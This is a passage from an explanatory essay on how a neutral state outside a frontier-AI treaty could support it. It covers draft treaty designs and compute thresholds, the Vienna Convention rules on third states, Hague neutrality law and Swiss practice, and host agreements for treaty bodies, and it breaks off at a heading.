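# What a neutral state outside the treaty can do for an international agreement on frontier AI

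## Agreements on frontier AI and what it means to stay outside one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the large-scale computing that companies use to build them. Companies train these systems by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the finished model behaves. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. An international agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty in which states limit such training, or make it conditional on checks, and let others verify that they comply. No such treaty is in force, but governments, companies and researchers are discussing what one might contain. A state that did not want to join could still help the treaty work, for instance by hosting talks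 or lending inspectors.

The dangers that prompt calls for a treaty range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to a loss of human control over AI systems, though experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that had appeared since 2023. Many of the researchers it covers consider national laws alone inadequate. The supply chain for AI chips crosses borders, so checking compliance requires cooperation. The harm would cross borders too, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. Companies face the same pressure. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In late November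 it proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and the two governments have agreed on little of substance so far. In Peru in November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September 2026 they added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House account in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump announced that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He appears to have given no details of what these would be or when anyone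 would negotiate them, judging by KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement on the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Nothing either government has made public limits the size of the models the other may train.

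It is hard to say whether they will go further. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could come to threaten human survival, though jacquesthibs (2026) pointed out in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article does not call for a slowdown. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to restrict a capability. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This kind of suspicion is the main reason to think a third state might be able to help.

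### A full draft from 2025

No treaty on frontier AI exists yet, so a discussion of how outsiders could help one has to work from a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a good reference case because it is so complete, with full articles, commentary and precedents. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. Governments are nowhere near adopting the draft, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will does not yet exist.

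An Executive Council governs the agreement, initially with the United States and China as its only members. The reasoning is that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, whereas if both countries paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for a third country to catch up. The draft therefore needs both powers at its centre and nearly every other country as a party. The Council acts by consensus. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections (inspections of a site that another party suspects) and appoints a Director-General to head the Coalition Technical Body. This body tracks chips, checks what they are running and keeps a list of permitted training methods from day to day. Either Council member can veto the body's decisions.

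Four numbers carry most of the weight:

| Limit | Level | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No party may permit a training run above this size |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No party may permit further training above this size on an existing model, chiefly one that predates the agreement |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | A run above this size needs a report in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot, and monitoring |
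| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit applies to each cluster, not to a country's total. Smaller sets of chips may stay outside the monitored facilities as long as nobody networks them together, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring, or trains a prohibited model on them.

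Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size, 16 H100s, could cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would find it impractical to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format that suits AI training. At half of their full speed, which is realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A training run at that rate would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

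The numbers are guesses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The strict limit is a little below the computing used to train models that were already public in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed limit would also become less strict over time. On the trend they cite, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and in an emergency it lets the Director-General change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, before the Council has to approve.

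Finding the chips looks like the weaker point. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and say that finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. To find small clusters, the agreement would depend on each government's willingness to search its own territory, using sales records and interviews, while foreign inspectors watch. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate.

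### A lighter proposal

Scholefield and colleagues ended their review, in March 2025, with a proposal of their own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". It too starts from a computing threshold, but crossing the threshold brings oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and the way the company governs itself. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that Britain, Japan and several other governments have set up to study and test advanced AI, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Otherwise the work goes on. (Other proposals in the review put their thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is less of an outlier on the number than on what happens above it.)

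The two designs differ mostly over whether anyone can tell a dangerous model from a safe one in time. Scholefield and colleagues admit that researchers generally consider AI model testing an immature science, and they cite the British institute's own warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They would still build on the tests, since the treaty could start with measures that are available now and adapt as the research improves. Scher and colleagues would limit training itself, because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. They acknowledge that this rule would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and a reader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is very low will not find that loss justified.

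### The jobs that an agreement creates

Both designs create roughly the same work, though on different scales. Somebody has to supply:

- A place to negotiate, for the original text and then for its revisions. Thresholds age quickly. Under one draft in Scholefield and colleagues' review, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider theirs.
- A secretariat. The Coalition Technical Body has seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal affairs, and its staff would need offices and a government willing to host them.
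- Secure technical sites. The monitored data centres are on the parties' own territory, but the Technical Body may also demand copies of a model while its training is under way, and it would have to keep those model weights somewhere that thieves and intelligence services cannot reach. Some proposals add an international laboratory with the sole right to build the largest models, which would be a far bigger thing to host.
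- Money. The members of the Executive Council pay the regular budget in the 2025 draft, so at first the whole bill goes to Washington and Beijing.
- Inspectors, who check inventories of chips, observe transfers, review training code and withhold approval when something looks wrong.
- A channel for emergencies, such as signs of a secret training run or an AI system that has broken into another country's networks.

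The 2025 draft leaves the funding and much of the inspection to the two leading powers. But several of these jobs don't obviously require a party to the treaty, because a conference hall or a bank transfer works equally well whoever provides it. Whether a state could take on one of these jobs without also accepting the training limits depends on the law of treaties.

### Parties, signatories and outsiders

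A party to a treaty is a state that has consented to be bound by it and for which the treaty is in force. A signatory has signed the treaty, but many treaties also require ratification, a later formal act of consent, before their main obligations apply. Until then, the signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A non-signatory has neither signed the treaty nor joined it by any other route, and has no obligations under it.

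These rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Convention. China became a party in 1997. In the Convention, a "third State" is any state that is not a party to a given treaty, and articles 34 to 37 cover how a treaty can affect one.

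Article 34 sets the general rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. If the United States and China agreed between themselves to ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP anywhere on Earth, a non-signatory would still have no legal duty under the treaty to comply. They could still put pressure on it, for example by denying outsiders the chips, as the 2025 draft does.

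Under article 35, a third state acquires a duty only if the parties intended a provision of the treaty to establish it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the articles, explained that this in effect creates a second agreement, between the parties and the third state, which is the basis of the duty. Article 36 makes rights easier to acquire. The parties must intend to grant the right, but the Convention presumes the third state's assent until there is some sign to the contrary. A state that uses the right must respect its conditions.

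Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted a duty, removing or altering it requires the consent of both the parties and the third state, unless they had agreed otherwise. A third state's right is less secure. The parties may withdraw it without the third state's consent, unless it is clear that they intended to require that consent.

The nearest precedent in the draft is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it has declared several times that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The case shows that an outsider can take on inspection duties in practice. It illustrates article 35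 poorly, though, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and the inspections rest on a separate agreement.

Suppose a state with a busy international airport refuses the training limits but is willing to protect inspectors who change planes there. Transit would matter because, under the draft, inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within twelve hours of landing at an international airport.

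First, the state does not sign the agreement. Under article 34, the agreement then does not bind it, so the state breaches no obligation if a company on its territory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. Next, the parties include a clause in their agreement under which any non-party that accepts the article in writing shall let inspectors pass and shall protect them, their papers and their sealed equipment from arrest, search and seizure. If the clause opened with "Each Party shall", it would show no intention to bind non-parties, and article 35 would not apply. Finally, the state's foreign ministry sends the parties a note accepting only that article, since a friendly remark by the minister at a press conference would not count as acceptance.

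If the airport police seize an inspector's laptop, the state has broken an international obligation. It must answer to the parties for the breach and can't defend itself by saying that it never joined. Article 37 also prevents it from cancelling its note on its own. For a neutral state, this restriction could be the most important part of the bargain. If the United States and China went to war, the state might urgently want to stop moving one side's inspectors through its territory, so it would be wise to get the parties to agree to a right of suspension before it sends the note. The parties might also promise it advance notice of every transit, on condition that it keeps the itineraries secret. The state doesn't have to accept that promise in writing, but unless the text shows that the promise is permanent, the parties could withdraw it while the state remained bound by its own duty.

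Diplomats might well prefer a short separate treaty on transit, to which the airport state would be a full party. Under either route, the state takes on one duty in writing and leaves the limits on AI to others. The law of treaties therefore lets an outsider accept a single job and decline everything else. That leaves open which of these jobs an outsider can do, how useful it would be, how its help would look to a state that opposed the agreement, and whether it could help and stay neutral.

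## What neutrality requires in law and in policy

In international law, a neutral state is one that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states. The law of neutrality sets out what such a state owes to the countries at war and what they owe to it. People also call a state neutral because it avoids alliances, stays on good terms with everyone or chairs a negotiation fairly. A state can do all of that without being neutral in the legal sense, and a state that is neutral in law can fail to do some of it. Five ideas are easy to confuse:

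| Term | Meaning | A state that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality in a particular war | A decision to stay out of one conflict between other states | Jordan, which declared itself neutral in the Gulf War in 1990 |
| Permanent neutrality | A standing commitment to stay out of all such wars, which also limits what a state may promise in peacetime | Switzerland and Austria |
| Neutrality policy | What a neutral state does beyond its legal duties so that others believe it will stay neutral | Switzerland, when it refused American military flights before the Iraq war of 2003 had begun |
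| Non-alignment | A refusal to join any military alliance | India |
| Impartiality in a task | Treating the sides alike in one particular job | Türkiye, a NATO member, when it helped to broker grain shipments between Russia and Ukraine in 2022 |

The first four distinctions follow the Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022), which explained Swiss practice after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Neutral states are always non-aligned, since a promise of mutual defence could oblige them to fight, but many non-aligned states are not neutral. India, for example, has not explicitly condemned the invasion or adopted sanctions. The Swiss government describes that stance as political and unrelated to the law of neutrality, so India can presumably change it whenever its interests change.

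Neutral states vary in their commitment to neutrality. Ireland's policy of staying out of military alliances has no basis in customary international law or national legislation. Costa Rica proclaimed permanent neutrality in 1983 and has no army, whereas Switzerland considers an army necessary because a neutral state has to be able to stop others from using its territory.

### The Hague duties

Two conventions of 18 October 1907 contain most of the written law of neutrality. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), or Hague V, covers war on land. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), or Hague XIII, covers war at sea.

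Article 1 of Hague V makes neutral territory inviolable, which is the main benefit a neutral state receives in return for its duties. Article 2 forbids belligerents (the states at war) to move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across that territory. Article 3 forbids them to set up a wireless station there, or any other apparatus for communicating with their forces. It also forbids them to use a station they built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages. Article 4 forbids raising combat units or opening recruiting offices on neutral soil. Under article 5, the neutral state must not allow any of these acts on its territory.

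Article 5 of Hague XIII also bars belligerents from using neutral ports and waters as a base for naval operations. The neutral state's duty is slightly less strict at sea, where article 25 requires only the surveillance that its means allow. If a neutral state has to resist a violation by force, article 10 of Hague V bars others from treating that resistance as a hostile act.

The rules on supplies distinguish between governments and private companies. Article 6 of Hague XIII forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind, directly or indirectly. But under article 7 of both Hague V and Hague XIII, the government need not stop private companies from exporting arms or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". A private manufacturer in a neutral country may therefore sell shells to a country at war even though its own government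 may not. Article 18 of Hague V treats private loans to a belligerent in much the same way, as long as neither the lender nor the money comes from the enemy's side.

Under Article 8, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables or wireless apparatus, whether the state or a company owns them. The drafters had public telegraph traffic in mind, and it is unsettled how far their rules on stations and cables apply to a modern data centre.

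Articles 7 and 8 of Hague V leave a neutral state free to impose restrictions, but Article 9 requires it to apply them impartially to both belligerents. A neutral government has no duty to ban private sales of ammunition, for example, but if it bans sales to one side, it must also ban sales to the other. It must also ensure that private owners of cables treat both sides alike. The preamble to Hague XIII adds that a neutral state should not change its rules during a war unless experience shows that it must do so to protect its own rights.

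The conventions apply only between states that have joined them, and only if every belligerent has joined. This limit matters less than it seems to, because the law of neutrality is also part of customary international law, according to *Neutrality* (2026), a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). The law's vagueness is a bigger problem. As the Swiss Federal Council acknowledges, there are few rules and little case law, and a term such as "militarily relevant goods" can mean different things in different wars.

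National law can be stricter than the Hague rules. Switzerland's War Materiel Act forbids licences for private arms exports to any country involved in an international armed conflict. In March 2026 the government stopped authorising new arms exports to the United States because of the war in Iran, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US*.

### When the duties begin and end

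The duties of neutrality begin when one state declares war on another or when fighting between states starts. They do not apply to civil wars. If the United Nations Security Council finds that a state has broken the peace and orders or authorises measures against it, the Swiss Federal Council considers the law of neutrality suspended for those measures. Switzerland could therefore approve military transit for the NATO operation in Libya in 2011. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it vetoed any such decision, so the Swiss government concluded that it owed the duties of a neutral to both sides, even though more than 140 states had condemned the invasion in the General Assembly.

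A peacetime treaty on frontier AI would not trigger these duties. A state could host the treaty's secretariat for years without article 5 of Hague V applying. The question of whether it applies would arise if two of the treaty's parties went to war with each other.

It is harder to say when the duties end. They should lapse with the conflict, but an army may remain as an occupier after most of the shooting has stopped. The Lieber Institute's *The Law of Neutrality in Situations of Belligerent Occupation* describes two views. One is that the duties stop once the fighting falls below the level of an armed conflict. The other is that they continue, because occupation is a residual form of military action. Supporters of the second view can also cite the Fourth Geneva Convention, whose rules for citizens of neutral states in occupied territory seem to imply that there are still neutrals at that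 stage.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a state that stays out of a war has to be neutral. Tang (2026) argues that the law of neutrality binds all third states, which are neutral by default, and forbids assistance that carries a material risk of escalating the war. Schmid (2024), in *Optional but not qualified*, finds it plausible that neutrality has become optional for the vast majority of states, which may instead be "non-belligerent", neither fighting nor accepting a neutral's duties. Schmid still thinks that a state that is neutral may not arm either side. Wentker (2024), in *The Armed Attack Exception to Neutrality in International Peace and Security Law*, would allow an exception for help to the victim of an armed attack.

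This matters a great deal to the many governments that have armed Ukraine, but less to Switzerland, which has already accepted the duties of neutrality and reads them as forbidding arms supplies to either side.

### What permanent neutrality adds in peacetime

A permanently neutral state has committed itself to staying neutral in future wars, so even in peacetime it must avoid promises that would conflict with that commitment. Swiss officials call this the anticipatory effect of neutrality. It does not bind a state that decides whether to be neutral when each war starts. As the FDFA's *Neutrality and security policy* (2026) explains, Switzerland may train and share information with a partner that is not at war with another state, but it may not take on obligations or dependencies that would prevent it from staying neutral if that partner later went to war. Switzerland therefore cannot join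 NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

Switzerland also writes suspension clauses into its military cooperation agreements so that it can stop performing them without the other side's consent if they begin to conflict with neutrality. The airport state's promise to protect inspectors in transit would need the same kind of clause.

The scope of the anticipatory effect has changed over time. During the Cold War, Switzerland read it broadly enough to stay out of the United Nations, which it joined only in 2002. Yet in 1951, mainly under American pressure, it secretly agreed to take part in the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Communist bloc. A rival that learned of such an agreement would have had good reason to doubt Switzerland's professed neutrality.

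Austria has the same legal status as Switzerland but acquired it differently. The Swiss Confederation, which lay between France and the Habsburg lands and had religious quarrels at home, developed a habit of staying out of its neighbours' wars. The great powers recognised its permanent neutrality in 1815 as being in Europe's interest. Austria declared its neutrality in 1955, during negotiations on the withdrawal of the Allied forces that had occupied it since the Second World War. Its leaders had signed a memorandum promising neutrality "like Switzerland", according to E-International Relations.

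The Austrians then departed from the model almost immediately. One of their first steps was to apply for membership of the United Nations, which Switzerland had ruled out for itself as incompatible with neutrality. (Decades later, Swiss advocates of joining cited Austria as proof that a neutral state could.)

Austria is also in the European Union, and Switzerland is not. When it joined, Austria agreed to take a full part in the Union's common foreign and security policy, and in practice it does not apply the law of neutrality to decisions made under that policy. When the Union decided to supply arms to Ukraine, Austria used "constructive abstention", which allows a member to let a decision go ahead without having to carry it out. Switzerland decides case by case whether to follow the Union. Two states can therefore have the same legal status and accept quite different limits on what they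 do in peacetime.

### Law, policy and the sanctions on Russia

Neutrality policy covers what the law leaves open. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States asked for general permission to fly over Switzerland. No war had begun, so the law of neutrality did not yet apply. The Swiss government banned military overflights anyway, because it could see the preparations for war and wanted its neutrality to remain credible.

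Economic sanctions mostly fall into this area, since the law of neutrality neither requires nor prohibits them as such. Switzerland has decided case by case whether to adopt them. In 2011 it declined to join the European Union's oil embargo on Iran, largely because it was representing American interests in Tehran and thought that work more valuable. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Switzerland was chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and trying to mediate. It adopted the sanctions directly related to the annexation, but otherwise only made sure that nobody used its territory to get around the Union's measures.

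In 2022 the Swiss government went much further. Four days after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it decided to adopt the first packages of EU sanctions in full. Swissinfo's *Russia sanctions at heart of Swiss neutrality vote* (2026) reports that it has since adopted almost all of the EU's 21 rounds except, notably, a provision on the overseas subsidiaries of Swiss companies. On 1 July 2026 it held CHF8.5 billion ($10.5 billion) in frozen financial assets. The sanctions mattered because about 75% of the trade in Russian coal and 60% of the trade in Russian oil passed through Switzerland before the war.

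The duty of equal treatment still applied to goods with military uses. Because the Swiss government had restricted exports of certain military goods to Russia, it had to restrict them to Ukraine as well. It refused helmets and bulletproof vests for Ukrainian soldiers but approved tents, blankets and medicines for civilians. It also refused to let Germany and Denmark pass on Swiss-made weapons. European Pravda's *Why Switzerland has sanctioned Ukraine and how it could be lifted* (2026) points out that the legal basis is inconsistent, since the measures against Russia rest on Switzerland's Embargo Act while those affecting Ukraine have no such basis in legislation.

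Russia nevertheless put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly states" and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Russia. Swiss restraint over arms also irritated the other side. In 2022 the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged that views of Swiss neutrality had become negative in Europe and English-speaking countries, while they remained largely favourable in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

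### The vote of September 2026

Opponents of the sanctions gathered signatures for a popular initiative, a Swiss procedure that lets citizens force a vote on changing the constitution. The constitution tells the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality but does not define it. The initiative would have added an article 54a, and the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Wahrung der schweizerischen Neutralität (Neutralitätsinitiative)»* gives its wording. Its main terms were:

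- Swiss neutrality is perpetual and armed.
- Switzerland joins no military or defence alliance, and cooperates with one only if someone attacks it directly or prepares to do so.
- It takes no part in wars between other states and imposes no "non-military coercive measures" on a belligerent. The exceptions are its obligations to the United Nations and measures to stop others from evading foreign sanctions.
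- It uses its neutrality to prevent and resolve conflicts, and is available as a mediator.

The third term would have moved Switzerland back to something close to its practice of 2014.

Christoph Blocher, the former leader of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, was the best-known supporter. He argued that a state can violate neutrality by starving a belligerent as well as by shooting at it, and that sanctions had made Switzerland a party to the conflict, according to Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?*. Supporters added that economic coercion often harms civilians and that only a strict and permanent rule is reliable. Blocher also credited armed neutrality with 200 years without war. That argument is weakened by the French invasion of 1798, which came after the Confederation had officially declared itself neutral in 1674.

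The Swiss Federal Council replied in *Neutrality initiative* (2026) that sanctions are compatible with neutrality and that a fixed rule would prevent it from weighing each case. It also objected to the limits on military cooperation, arguing that it would be too late to start working with other countries after an attack. The government had argued earlier that staying out of sanctions isn't neutral in its effects either, warning in a 1993 white paper that other countries might see a refusal to join United Nations sanctions as favouring their target. Swissinfo's blunter explanation for 2022 is that standing aside would have damaged relations with Brussels and Washington more than Switzerland could bear.

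On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters rejected the initiative, according to the FDFA. Every canton voted against it, as Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was not a vote against neutrality, and polling partly supports him. In a survey from early in the year, cited by Swissinfo (2026), 80% of respondents favoured neutrality. But 56% also favoured supplying weapons to Ukraine, which the government could not do from its own stocks without breaking the law of neutrality as it understands it. Many voters seem to value neutrality but disagree with lawyers about what it means.

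Both camps said they wanted credible neutrality, but Blocher's supporters worried about a belligerent that no longer believed in it, while the government worried about neighbours who might stop seeing the point of it. With a fixed rule, foreign governments would have known more exactly what to expect. After the result, they depend on the judgement of whoever governs in Bern, within the limits of the Hague duties.

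### Three test cases

A state that imposes sanctions on one belligerent and sends arms to neither can still be neutral in law, and even permanently neutral, as Switzerland claims to be, if its sanctions comply with article 9 of Hague V. Under that article, any restriction on exports that could be of use to an army must apply to both sides. Which goods this covers depends on the war. In 1999 the Swiss government treated oil as militarily relevant to Yugoslavia, which had no reserves of its own. Joining the EU oil embargo would have meant imposing one on NATO countries too, so Switzerland stayed out. Even a state that complies with article 9 has not treated the two economies impartially, and the sanctioned side may refuse its services for that reason.

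A non-aligned state that sells arms to both belligerents on identical terms is impartial as a supplier. It still breaches article 6 of Hague XIII if the weapons come from the government, because the article has no exception for supplying both sides equally. Article 7 permits sales by private companies, but the distinction is less clear when a manufacturer is linked to the state. During the Iraq war of 2003, the Swiss government required RUAG, an arms company with close ties to the state, to certify in writing that its exports would not be used in the fighting.

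Finally, a member of an alliance can mediate fairly between two states at war. It cannot be permanently neutral, but it may be neutral in that war if its alliance does not oblige it to take part. The United States, a NATO member, declared itself neutral in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. A mediator does not strictly need to be neutral, either. The Swiss Federal Council, which has an interest in saying otherwise, accepts that neutrality is no longer an absolute requirement for good offices, the help a third state gives in bringing disputing states together. It says only that neutrality lends such help credibility. An allied mediator can run fair talks while its alliance stays out of the war, but it might have to join in if the fighting reached one of its allies.

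## Hosting negotiations and treaty bodies

Hosting is probably the easiest job to give a state outside the treaty. For a conference, the host supplies a building, interpreters, police and visas for everyone on the delegations' lists. A permanent secretariat needs all of that for decades, along with legal protection for its staff and files.

Hosting is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Switzerland will host the next in a series of international AI summits in Geneva in June 2027, and the main event should cost about CHF 6 million, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is roughly what 240 H100 chips cost in 2025. Supporting Geneva as a host city for international organisations costs more. In July 2025 a Swiss official announced that his government had approved CHF 269 million to stabilise and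 strengthen the city in that role, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

A host state can supply rooms more easily than secure communications. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that spies had infected computers at venues linked to the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, and Swiss prosecutors seized equipment in Geneva. Talks on frontier AI would also attract spies, so delegations would be wise to bring their own equipment.

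Governments might also hesitate to rely on a neutral host's equipment. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments while the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, and Chinese officials may well be just as wary if Switzerland offers to run the conference network.

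### What a host agreement contains

A host agreement is a treaty in which a state lets an international body work on its territory and grants it immunities. It is separate from the treaty that the body serves. Three texts from the 1940s have shaped many later agreements: the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, Switzerland's 1946 arrangement with the UN, and the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York.

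Suppose the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate in the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened its head office in Geneva. Its host agreement would need clauses like these:

| Clause | What the host promises | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal personality | The body can own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name | An office that has to rent and hire through one of its members |
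| Premises | Police and court officers enter only with the Director-General's consent | A search by the host, on its own account or as a favour to another state |
| Archives | Nobody may search or seize the body's files, wherever it keeps them | A local court ordering the body to hand over training code or a list of data centres |
| Communications | The body may use codes, couriers and sealed bags, free of censorship | The host opening inspectors' reports before the parties see them |
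| Immunity from suit | Local courts cannot hear claims against the body or freeze its money unless it agrees | An AI company suing because inspectors refused to approve a training run |
| Delegates and staff | Delegates and the most senior officials have broadly the immunity of diplomats, and other staff have immunity for their official acts | An arrest meant to influence a finding, or to punish one |
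| Entry | Delegates and staff get visas whatever the host thinks of their governments | The host deciding who may attend |
| Taxes and customs | The host does not tax the body's income or charge duty on its official equipment | The host collecting revenue from a budget that other states pay |
| Disputes | Disagreements about the agreement go to arbitrators | The host acting as judge of its own conduct |

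In return, the treaty body's staff must obey local law, and its head must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the body's work. The New York agreement also forbids the UN to let its headquarters become a refuge for people avoiding arrest.

Swiss agreements typically add two clauses that suit a neutral state. The first provides that Switzerland bears no international responsibility for what the organisation does on its soil. If inspectors accused China of hiding a data centre, China could not hold Switzerland legally responsible merely because the inspectors were based in Geneva. The second preserves the government's right to take precautions for Switzerland's security. Parties to an AI agreement would want to define that right narrowly, since the government might otherwise use it to shut the office in a crisis. They would also want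 a long notice period before any eviction and a guaranteed right to remove the archives.

### When hosts have tested the clauses

The visa clause has mattered in practice. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate to Switzerland, which was not then a UN member, and Arafat spoke in Geneva that December.

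Two more recent cases involve the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the Western states. In December 2022 Poland, which held the organisation's chair, refused to let Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, attend the ministerial meeting in Łódź. Two months later, Austria admitted Russian members of parliament to an OSCE assembly in Vienna, although some of them were under EU sanctions and legislators from many other countries had asked it to keep them out. The Austrian government replied that its legal obligations as the seat of the organisation left it no choice. Those obligations protected the Russians' access and gave Austria a reason to offer its critics.

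An AI agreement could run into this problem at its first meeting. A useful Chinese delegation might include engineers from companies under US sanctions, and a useful American one might include executives whom Beijing has banned. Either government could grant exceptions, but it could also refuse them.

Arbitration is a weaker protection. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's office at the UN in New York. The International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the headquarters agreement obliged the United States to go to arbitration, but it did not. The office stayed open because a federal judge in New York ruled that the new law did not apply to it. An international body therefore has good reason to examine the host's courts as well as the text of the agreement.

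### Hosts that stayed outside

A state that hosts a treaty body without joining the treaty accepts only the duties in its host agreement, because a treaty doesn't bind a state that has not consented to it. In 1946 the UN took over the League of Nations' buildings in Geneva for its European office. Switzerland didn't join the UN until 2002, and for those 56 years the Swiss government protected the office and its visitors without accepting the UN Charter.

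The Bank for International Settlements is a closer parallel to an AI agency. Germany's creditors set it up in 1930 to handle reparations from the First World War. According to the bank's own history, they could not agree on London, Brussels or Amsterdam as its location. They settled on Switzerland because no major power would have undue influence there, and on Basel because of its railway connections.

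Switzerland was not a party to the reparations settlement, but it signed a separate convention with Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan on the Bank for International Settlements. It promised to give the bank's charter the force of law and not to change it without the other governments' agreement. The charter protects the bank's property from seizure "in time of peace and in time of war". The parties to an AI agreement could likewise write the protections themselves and have the host enact them and give up the power to amend them alone.

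Austria hosts the consultative bodies of two arms control treaties that it never joined. The parties meet in Vienna to discuss compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Treaty on Open Skies (1992), which let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Geneva played a similar part in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to deal with questions about their first strategic arms agreements, and it held its regular sessions there. Commissions for later American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties also met in Geneva, although Switzerland could not have joined any of these two-party treaties.

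These cases show that a host can stay outside a treaty, but they are a weaker guide to how comfortable the parties would be with that arrangement for AI. Switzerland had no strategic missiles, so nobody worried about what it was building while the commission met. But it does have Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 units, each of which includes an H100-class processor. The 2025 draft would put any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. If Switzerland hosted the Technical Body and refused the limits, the inspectors would work a few hours by train from a large cluster they had no right to enter. The parties would probably ask for a separate assurance about Alps before they chose Geneva.

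### Geneva and AI so far

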